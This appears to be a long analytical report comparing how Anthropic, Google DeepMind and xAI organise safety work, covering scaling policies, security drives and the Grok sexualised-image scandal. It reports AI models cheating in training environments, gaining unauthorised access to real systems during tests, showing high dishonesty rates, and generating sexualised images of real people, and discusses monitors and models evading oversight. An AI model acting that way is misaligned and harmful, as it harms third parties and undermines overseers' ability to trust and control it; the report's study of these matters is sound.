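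A research team attached to Safeguards has an even wider job. Anthropic announced in 2025 that the team would study jailbreaks, automated red teaming and ways of monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". Covering both meanings of safety in one team makes technical sense, because a program that scans transcripts for signs of an attempted break-in can do so whether the idea came from the user or the model.

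The overlap is limited because the company can ban a user but has to retrain a model. Monitoring a model during training also risks teaching it to avoid the monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes adapting a new classifier for this reason before using it in training.

Readers of the hiring post argued about whether misuse work deserved talented people. One commenter thought misalignment was the greater danger and misuse through Anthropic's own service was the easier problem, adding that criminals could instead use stolen models or ones with freely downloadable weights. The new head of Safeguards replied that Anthropic's practices had influenced him when he was at Google DeepMind. Another commenter said the best reason to work on safeguards was that the methods might carry over to misalignment. If they do, that should happen in the research team.

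Anthropic says its alignment team trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether it stays so in a wide range of circumstances. The team's researchers publish on the Alignment Science blog. The Frontier Red Team works on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Its work includes giving outside officials evidence of emerging risks and building prototype defences, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*.

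Anthropic has published less about how its security department is organised, but the controls it planned in October 2024 give a fair idea of the work. Under that plan, employees who need model weights get temporary access after a colleague approves it and they confirm their identity with a hardware device. The security team reviews changes to infrastructure, plants fake model weights as bait for intruders, and has offices swept for listening devices.

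Much of what the teams share is information about failures. Safeguards engineers report patterns of abuse to researchers, who try to make the next model resist them. Results from outside testers go to both the safeguards staff and the people who fine-tune the model. In one case, experts at the child-safety organisation Thorn described common signals of grooming, which Anthropic used to update its classifiers, rules for users, model training and tests for future models.

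Deployment safety engineering is harder to find in this structure. The Engineering group builds the systems that make Claude "reliable and trustworthy", but none of the safety teams focuses mainly on ordinary errors.

### One threshold, two standards

The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, connects the teams. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. This made the teams depend on one another. Once evaluators decided that a model had crossed a threshold, other teams had to have their protections ready, and a delay in one team could hold up the whole company.

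In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 consists of two standards, each addressing a different route to the same harm.

| | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | A user gets dangerous help from the released model | Someone steals the model's weights |
| Controls planned in 2024 | Vetting of users who need looser limits; live classifiers; slower checks afterwards; quick repair of jailbreaks | Brief, approved access to weights; only trusted software on staff computers; central logs; simulated attacks |
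| Department closest to the work | Safeguards | Security |

The deployment side saves money on its slower checks. Under the 2024 plan, a small, cheap model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one for detailed analysis. The results would then help update the live classifiers. The security side can't rely on later checks in the same way, because a thief who has copied the weights keeps them.

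The threat behind the activation was that many people with basic technical training might get help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that that many people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any subject, than through theft. It gave this as one reason for narrowing the security standard that same month to exclude sophisticated insiders. But a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model, so the argument depends heavily on theft being unlikely.

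Even then, the promise to wait had an exception. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were.

### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

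Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. In other cases, the rules no longer require a pause when the security team isn't ready, so the team has to persuade the people in charge to pause.

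The teams' work now appears together mainly in two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The company assesses its own progress, though the comparison with outside participants makes this assessment somewhat more credible.

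The second kind of document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It combines the teams' evidence into an overall judgement and has to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Weight security protects against theft, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists it among the measures for blocking a misaligned model inside the company, alongside sandboxes and reviews of code changes.

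The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, give final approval to each Risk Report and any development or release plans that follow from it. The officer also approves relevant decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of violations. The officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

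The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision after it has been made. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board over time. Both must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger that other developers already create. This extra check is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always make that claim. The Trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

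At least 200 employees receive the full report. Staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member.

These arrangements all concern catastrophic risk, while most trust and safety work falls under Anthropic's Usage Policy. The scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, covers them.

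Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its highest threshold, the one for automated AI research, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, because one concerns the company's direction and the other a single model. The policy requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so on a literal reading the filing alone does not trigger one.

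At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4, the second-highest of RAND's levels. Its own plan is less definite. The company promises ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for threats from both people and models.

On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The pause resembles what the 2023 promise was supposed to produce, but because management chose it, management can also end it.

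### The spring 2026 security drive

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its protections. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that ordinary access controls could not handle, and engineers kept adding infrastructure.

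About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most did so by early summer. By then the company had cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. It had also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity.

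For a few months, then, the security team had something close to the power of refusal that RAND calls for at SL4. The drive is good evidence that staff can work across teams when management backs it. Product engineers could do useful security work because much of it consists of replacing old systems and removing unnecessary access. Moving them into alignment research might have achieved less. Anthropic's account leaves out the exit criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

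In a separate alignment effort the same month, Anthropic froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. Some of them had been rewarding models for cheating. Monitoring staff rebuilt the underlying software while the people responsible for the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty.

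Neither effort dealt properly with evaluations. Anthropic says the security drive missed them, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used software to review only a sample of the records afterwards. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside organisation's environment.

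A week before that disclosure, Anthropic's transparency pages described its security for outside testing, which helps explain the omission. The measures included checks on each user's access, multi-factor authentication, and settings that avoid storing the content of tests. They protect the model and its data but do little to stop the model from harming outsiders, and a company that stores no record of a test has less to examine later. The security team had focused on the systems it ran, while the danger arose on somebody else's computer during work meant to measure capabilities. Moving 150 engineers did not help with this risk because nobody had included it in their work.

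### The Cathedral intrusion

Another gap appeared in October 2026, this time in Anthropic's own business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked for the US government's former Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into those systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and internal chat messages about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post.

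Cathedral, working under Anthropic's bug bounty, called the result a wake-up call for American companies. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations. It also said it had accessed as little data as possible.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the outside products. Anthropic also said its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off access the same day. The researchers reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for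 national security, breaking the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

The two sides disagree more about what the intrusion means than about how it happened. Alex Stamos, the security specialist who gave the Stanford lecture on AI safety, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He said the researchers had found a real problem that is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

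The episode favours Anthropic on the narrow question of weight security, because the weights stayed out of reach. It does not show that a determined thief would have failed to take them, since Cathedral stopped and reported what it had found. The way in is also awkward for Anthropic, whose scaling policy recommends central controls on third-party applications to guard against opportunistic theft of weights. The main results the company published from the spring drive concern its own infrastructure rather than its suppliers' software.

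Design know-how is worth stealing too, as well as model weights. RAND later added it to its security scheme, and some of it may well appear in chat messages about advanced models.

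## Google DeepMind: an AI laboratory inside a company with older safety departments

OpenAI and Anthropic built their safety departments around their models, but Google employed moderators and security engineers long before it had a chatbot. When it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it was already removing videos from YouTube and defending Gmail against hackers. The laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models. It brought alignment and catastrophic-risk work to a company that already did trust and safety and information security, so staff may have to pass a problem with Gemini from the laboratory to the rest of Google, as well as from one team to another.

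### Laboratory and company

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists teams for technical safety, ethics, governance, security and public engagement. The laboratory also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for AI. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works with that council on extreme risks from future systems.

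The names on public announcements give some idea of who works together. The laboratory's heads of security (Four Flynn), responsibility (Helen King) and alignment research (Anca Dragan) announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

Outside the laboratory, Google has content policies on subjects such as child safety, sexual content and medical information, and a Prohibited Use Policy against misuse of its products (Google, 2026). The laboratory protects Gemini with the security infrastructure that Google uses for its other services. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks criminals and state-backed hackers, has published accounts of their attempts to use Gemini.

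| Job | Inside the laboratory | In the rest of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Training Gemini to refuse | Content rules, moderators, investigators |
| Deployment safety engineering | Tests of the model | Product groups, such as the one behind the Gemini app |
| Alignment and catastrophic-risk work | Technical safety team, AGI Safety Council | Responsibility team, under a plan for September 2026 |
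| Weight security | The laboratory's own security team | Shared infrastructure and central security staff |

The product groups matter more to safety as Gemini takes on more tasks. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes the app as changing from a chatbot into a personal assistant that acts for its users and is increasingly part of other Google apps. If Gemini obeyed a prompt injection in someone's email, the laboratory could retrain the model, but the Gmail team would have to change what Gemini may do with messages from strangers, and other departments would look for the sender. The Frontier Safety Framework does not settle who could switch the feature off in the meantime, because it covers only much larger harms.

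### The responsibility team and global affairs

In August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a change of leadership at the laboratory (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu began leading it from California, and Demis Hassabis, until then its chief executive, became chairman, a strategic role. According to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Google was under pressure after delays and departures and wanted quick results.

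Later that month, news came that Google also planned to move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of the laboratory in early September. The team would join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that some people inside the company worried the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Darth Sahara (2026) reported for the Russian technology site iXBT that the team's work includes assessing whether Gemini could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

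This is close to the opposite of what OpenAI did in July, when it put its safety teams under research. The usual argument for separation is that a team in global affairs does not need the head of Gemini's permission to criticise Gemini. But its new managers deal with governments. They may want to hear about a danger early, since a scandal would make their job harder, but they may also prefer that nobody writes the danger down too plainly. The team would also lose the early view of training that OpenAI's merger was supposed to give its safety staff.

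### The Frontier Safety Framework

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) covers misuse in three areas (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), plus a combined category for AI research and misalignment. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework, but Google DeepMind has kept manipulation, though it warns that its research on the subject is at an early stage.

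The framework depends on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model's capabilities would pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Staff normally test a new model against both before its first release outside Google. An alert threshold a little below each critical level is meant to give them time to prepare.

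If a model reaches a threshold, the framework calls for two kinds of measures.

| | Deployment measures | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent misuse of the model, or misaligned behaviour, once it is in use | Prevent theft or alteration of the weights |
| Examples | Safety training, monitoring, account moderation, repair of jailbreaks | Access controls, background checks, insider-risk teams |
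| When Google requires them | Before outside release; for AI research and misalignment, also before high-risk use inside Google | For further development as well as release |
| Test of adequacy | An assessment of the remaining risk and, at critical levels, a safety case | A recommended security level, or Google's judgement that existing security is adequate |
| Who approves | "The appropriate governance function" | No body specified |

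A safety case is a structured argument, open to challenge, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Only the deployment side has a formal review by someone other than the people who prepared the measures, and Google DeepMind does not identify the reviewer. The governance section, new in version 3.1, is three sentences long. Google DeepMind states there that Google has clearly defined who assesses and reduces risks, but it does not name any person, team or council. Version 2.0, from February 2025, listed the laboratory's two councils and a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new thresholds and tighter security but calls the governance section "thin".

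For security, Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but does not commit to the specific measures in RAND's benchmarks. It now assigns "Security Level 2+" to all three kinds of misuse. This is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The attention to insiders is sensible, given that an engineer has already stolen AI secrets from Google. Google DeepMind assigns SL3 to a model that substantially speeds up AI progress. It assigns SL4 to one that could fully replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost, with the proviso that the whole industry must adopt that level.

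Google DeepMind stops at 2+ for weapons because, it argues, the people such a model would help most are poorly equipped to steal it. Anthropic made a similar argument when it narrowed its own standard, and the argument has the same weak point here. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the model, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much. The framework also lets Google treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer relied on that clause, the standard could stay low indefinitely.

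### Misalignment, and a test that went wrong

Misalignment was an exploratory category in version 3.0 but now has its own Tracked Capability Level, "Stealth and Situational Awareness". By Google DeepMind's definition, a model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out its significantly undermining human control. After that, staff periodically assess the model's tendencies, its abilities and the defences against it. These assessments cover risky uses inside Google, such as having the model build security infrastructure. Staff can also monitor the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

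This process replaces an earlier experiment, but it is lighter than the one for critical levels and requires no safety case. Google may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. That judgment relies heavily on alignment tests, which a deceptive model might recognize as tests. Security staff are also involved, because controls that keep thieves from copying the weights also help stop a model from copying itself.

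In May 2026, about a month after Gemini 3.1 came out, a Gemini model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into three companies' systems. Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation, according to *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026).

The framework would probably not have caught the problem in advance. It requires approval before outside releases and certain high-risk uses inside the company, and a capability test is not clearly either one, even though staff deliberately ask a model to attack things during a cybersecurity test. The framework also does not establish which department should have warned the three companies. The laboratory had the model, while Google's central security staff had experience handling intrusions, though usually with Google as the victim.

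### The papers for Gemini 4 Argon

Google has not always published its safety documents on time. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the short document that describes a model and its safety results. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google may have run the safety tests, but outsiders could not check without the card.

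By that November the company was publishing two documents for a major release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a general description of the model, including its known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers only severe risks: weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, manipulation and, as an experiment, misalignment.

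Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers much more of the work in one place.

| Part of the report | What it covers | Meaning of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigations | Training, live safeguards, account enforcement, AI control, trusted access | Trust and safety; alignment |
| Misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Catastrophic-risk work |
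| Tests of safeguards | Coverage and jailbreaks, for weapons and cyberattacks | Trust and safety; catastrophic-risk work |
| Loss of control | Automation of AI research, escape from oversight, alignment | Alignment; catastrophic-risk work |

"AI control" means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned, and "trusted access" means special access for vetted users. The alignment assessment tests for cheating, overreach, and following a task's literal wording while missing its purpose. Similar faults led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

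AI is automating some parts of AI research, but people remain involved, and Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. If Google had found such acceleration, its security team would also have had to aim for SL3.

The report is organized by risks and measures rather than departments, so a reader can learn what Google did to make Argon safer without learning which department did it. For instance, it puts account enforcement, traditionally a job for trust and safety, beside model training, which only the laboratory can do. The release announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), is a little more informative. Dragan, who works on alignment, signed it on the company's behalf with Raluca Ada Popa, a computer-security researcher. King, who had signed for responsibility a year earlier, did not. That may reflect the planned move to global affairs,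 or it may mean nothing, since a byline is weak evidence of who had authority over a release.

### What the older departments are worth

Google's older departments help Google DeepMind most with securing its model weights. Anthropic had to pull engineers off its products to catch up, whereas Google DeepMind could build on systems that Google already tested by attacking them. Google's size is also a disadvantage, since more employees and more internal systems give an insider more places to start an attack.

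Trust and safety also benefits from Google's long experience, because rules on child abuse or dangerous medical claims take years of hard cases to work out. Google's threat analysts can connect a suspicious Gemini account with a hacking group they know from attacks elsewhere, whereas a company that sees only its own chatbot's logs would have less evidence.

The older departments help less with agents, because their moderators and security staff learned to deal with people who post harmful material or break into systems. When Gemini itself takes a harmful action inside a Google product, the product group sees the evidence first, the cause may lie in the laboratory's training, and security staff may have handled the most similar cases. Each hand-off between these groups takes time and loses some detail, and Google's experience is less useful if the people who have it are the last to hear about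 the problem.

Large companies in other industries manage hand-offs like these by writing down who decides. Google may well have done so internally, but OpenAI and Anthropic tell outsiders who approves a release. At Google, the "appropriate governance function" could be one of the laboratory's councils or a body in the parent company, and readers can't tell from the framework whether moving 90 risk assessors would change which body decides.

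## Grok's sexualised images: a content failure at a company with a catastrophic-risk policy

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. X, the social network Musk bought in 2022 when it was called Twitter, had a moderation department older than xAI. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok edited photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images when X users asked. At the time, xAI had a published policy on catastrophic risk and X had a safety team, but neither prevented the edits.

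### The images and the estimates

Most chatbots answer in private, but Grok also has an account on X, so a user can tag it under a stranger's photograph, ask for a change, and get the result as a public post. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI merged its editing tools into X in December, which let anyone with an account use them. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December. Users had noticed Grok undressing women in photographs before the merger, and one post about it in June drew more than 27 million views.

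The craze may have started when adult-content creators asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as advertising, according to research by the detection company Copyleaks cited in Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Almost immediately, users asked for similar pictures of women who had not consented. On 1 January a user complained that nothing properly stopped people from using the feature on children, and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Two days later Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account promised to remove such images and suspend the users.

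The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit. It used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH found that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. About 0.5% of the sample appeared to show sexualised children, which scales up to roughly 23,000 images.

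The figure for children therefore rests on about 100 images. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not check whether people had consented to the edits. This means that 3 million is not a count of victims or of illegal images.

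Other counts support the general scale. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 random Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Decoder, citing The New York Times and the CCDH, reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

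### Restrictions and investigations

xAI and X restricted the feature in steps. On 9 January they limited it to paying users, which critics described as making money from abuse. On 14 January they added technical barriers to undressing real people, and X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever these were illegal. The new limits had holes. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that they did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, and The Washington Post found that Americans could still make the images in the separate Grok app.

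X was also slow to remove the images Grok had posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it was investigating X and not xAI because the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom could therefore act on a picture that Grok posted on X, but not on the creation of the same picture in the standalone app. Also on 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces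 data protection law, opened its own investigation into both companies, including how xAI developed Grok.

Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Its investigation of X was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then, Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had not made a finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

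The European Commission began investigating X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The outcome was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) called the case a stress test for the DSA in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and India's government ordered X to review Grok. Some countries, including Malaysia, banned Grok. New safety measures led some of them to lift their bans, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

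### What xAI's framework covered

When the feature launched, xAI's policy on severe risks was a Risk Management Framework dated 20 August (xAI, 2025). The framework divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control, and set one numerical threshold for each.

| Part of the framework | What it covered | Whether Grok's images fell inside |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Mass violence, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure; above all, events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Only under a general instruction to refuse clearly criminal requests that risk severe harm |
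| Threshold for malicious use | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | No |
| Loss of control | Deception, flattery, escape from human control | No |
| Threshold for loss of control | Grok is dishonest less than half the time in a test of lying under pressure | No |
| Filters on requests and answers | Weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism | No |
| "Operational and societal risks" | Publishing information, outside review, information security | No |
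| Monitoring and response | Watching Grok's public behaviour on X; cutting off accounts; shutting down a system to avert a catastrophe | Partly, because the images were public |

The policy's general instruction to refuse comes closest to covering these images. A request for a sexual image of a child is criminal and risks severe harm, so Grok should have refused it. But xAI reserved its stronger safeguards for much larger harms and set no refusal targets outside biology and chemistry. A model that agreed to every request to undress someone in a photo could still have met both thresholds.

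Monitoring also should have helped. The abuse appeared on X, and xAI had described Grok's presence there as an advantage because staff could observe its public behaviour and respond quickly.

On 30 December, a day after the feature appeared, xAI (2025) replaced its August policy with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The framework adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It kept both numerical thresholds from the August policy. Under that policy, unnamed "risk owners" were responsible for reducing the risks that xAI identified. Under the framework, they also had to watch for critical incidents, including in public comments on X, so on paper somebody at xAI was responsible for noticing complaints posted there.

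xAI had probably drafted that version before the images spread, so it is weak evidence of what the company thought about them. The next version is harder to excuse. In June 2026 xAI (2026) added a category for harmful manipulation, mentioned fundamental rights, and listed integrations that materially increase risk among the possible reasons for new tests. It still had no category for sexual images, although xAI left itself room to assess other risks.

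xAI did have a rule against the images, in its acceptable use policy. That policy forbids pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. But it applies to users, and it does little unless the company has staff and software to enforce it.

### Who could have stopped the feature

Around the start of December, three senior people announced on X that they were leaving xAI: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Thorn, the child-safety organisation that had advised Anthropic on grooming, confirmed to CNN that it no longer worked directly with X. After the scandal, xAI advertised for safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. A trust and safety department would normally have done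 that work before the launch.

Most of the other information comes from current and former employees, many of them anonymous. Two people told the Post that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Two people also said that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. These staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. CNN's sources said X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted.

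Other claims each come from a single person. A worker on Grok's image generator saw requests to undress someone from the spring of 2025 and estimated that the generator had complied with about 90% of them. One source told CNN that, at a meeting Musk held shortly before the scandal, he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the generator. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation on safety to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions, and CNN received only an automatic reply accusing the press of lying.

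The accounts of the warnings are fairly credible because CNN and the Post both report them. CNN also cites a November report in The Information that X staff feared the image tool would spread illegal content, and that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* reports that, before these warnings, former workers had told Business Insider about AI-generated child abuse material on xAI's service.

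Moderation at X was poorly suited to the problem. The site usually found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which would not include a picture that Grok had just made. X's staff could take down posts and suspend accounts, but they could not change which images Grok would generate. Someone at xAI had to do that, and the restrictions of 9 and 14 January show that the company could act within days when its leaders wanted to. Musk could clearly have stopped the feature, but neither version of the framework that xAI used in December named anyone below him with the authority to hold a feature back.

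xAI lost more senior people afterwards. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk said some of the departures that winter were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI, as The Decoder's *xAI’s founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* recounts. *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* points out that the new organisation chart does not mention a safety team. These descriptions are hard to square with the job advertisements, though a company can advertise posts and leave them empty.

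### Too few people, or the wrong risks?

xAI may have lacked the staff and the will to prevent the failure, or its policy about mass casualties may have drawn attention away from ordinary abuse.

The first explains more, because the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain just as little about sexual images, so the gap in xAI's framework cannot by itself account for what happened. Rivals have had problems too. Researchers found videos of apparent minors in sexualised clothing on OpenAI's Sora app. But David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-editing service.

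xAI's work on catastrophic risk was weak as well. A week after publishing the August framework, the company announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above its own limit of 50%, according to *xAI’s new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the result mattered little because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. If mass-casualty risks had been absorbing the company's attention, it should at least have met its own thresholds for them.

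Blocking such images was technically difficult, which could partly excuse xAI, but it is a poor explanation for why Grok put strangers in bikinis when users simply asked. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, says in PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that users are very creative at getting round guardrails, even when a platform acts in good faith. That may explain why some images got through after 14 January. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can scan an image for a child and make the model more cautious, but that this means slower answers, more computing and some refusals of harmless requests. xAI had commercial reasons to avoid these drawbacks. Musk was pushing to make Grok more popular, and its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

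Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers' frameworks tend to focus on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and lack processes for detecting new threats. xAI's "AI safety" team worked on major harms, while the people at X who understood image abuse couldn't find their counterparts at xAI. But X's staff had noticed the danger and were warning management about it. The framework more likely contributed by letting xAI launch an image editor without requiring anyone to record that they had considered this kind of abuse.

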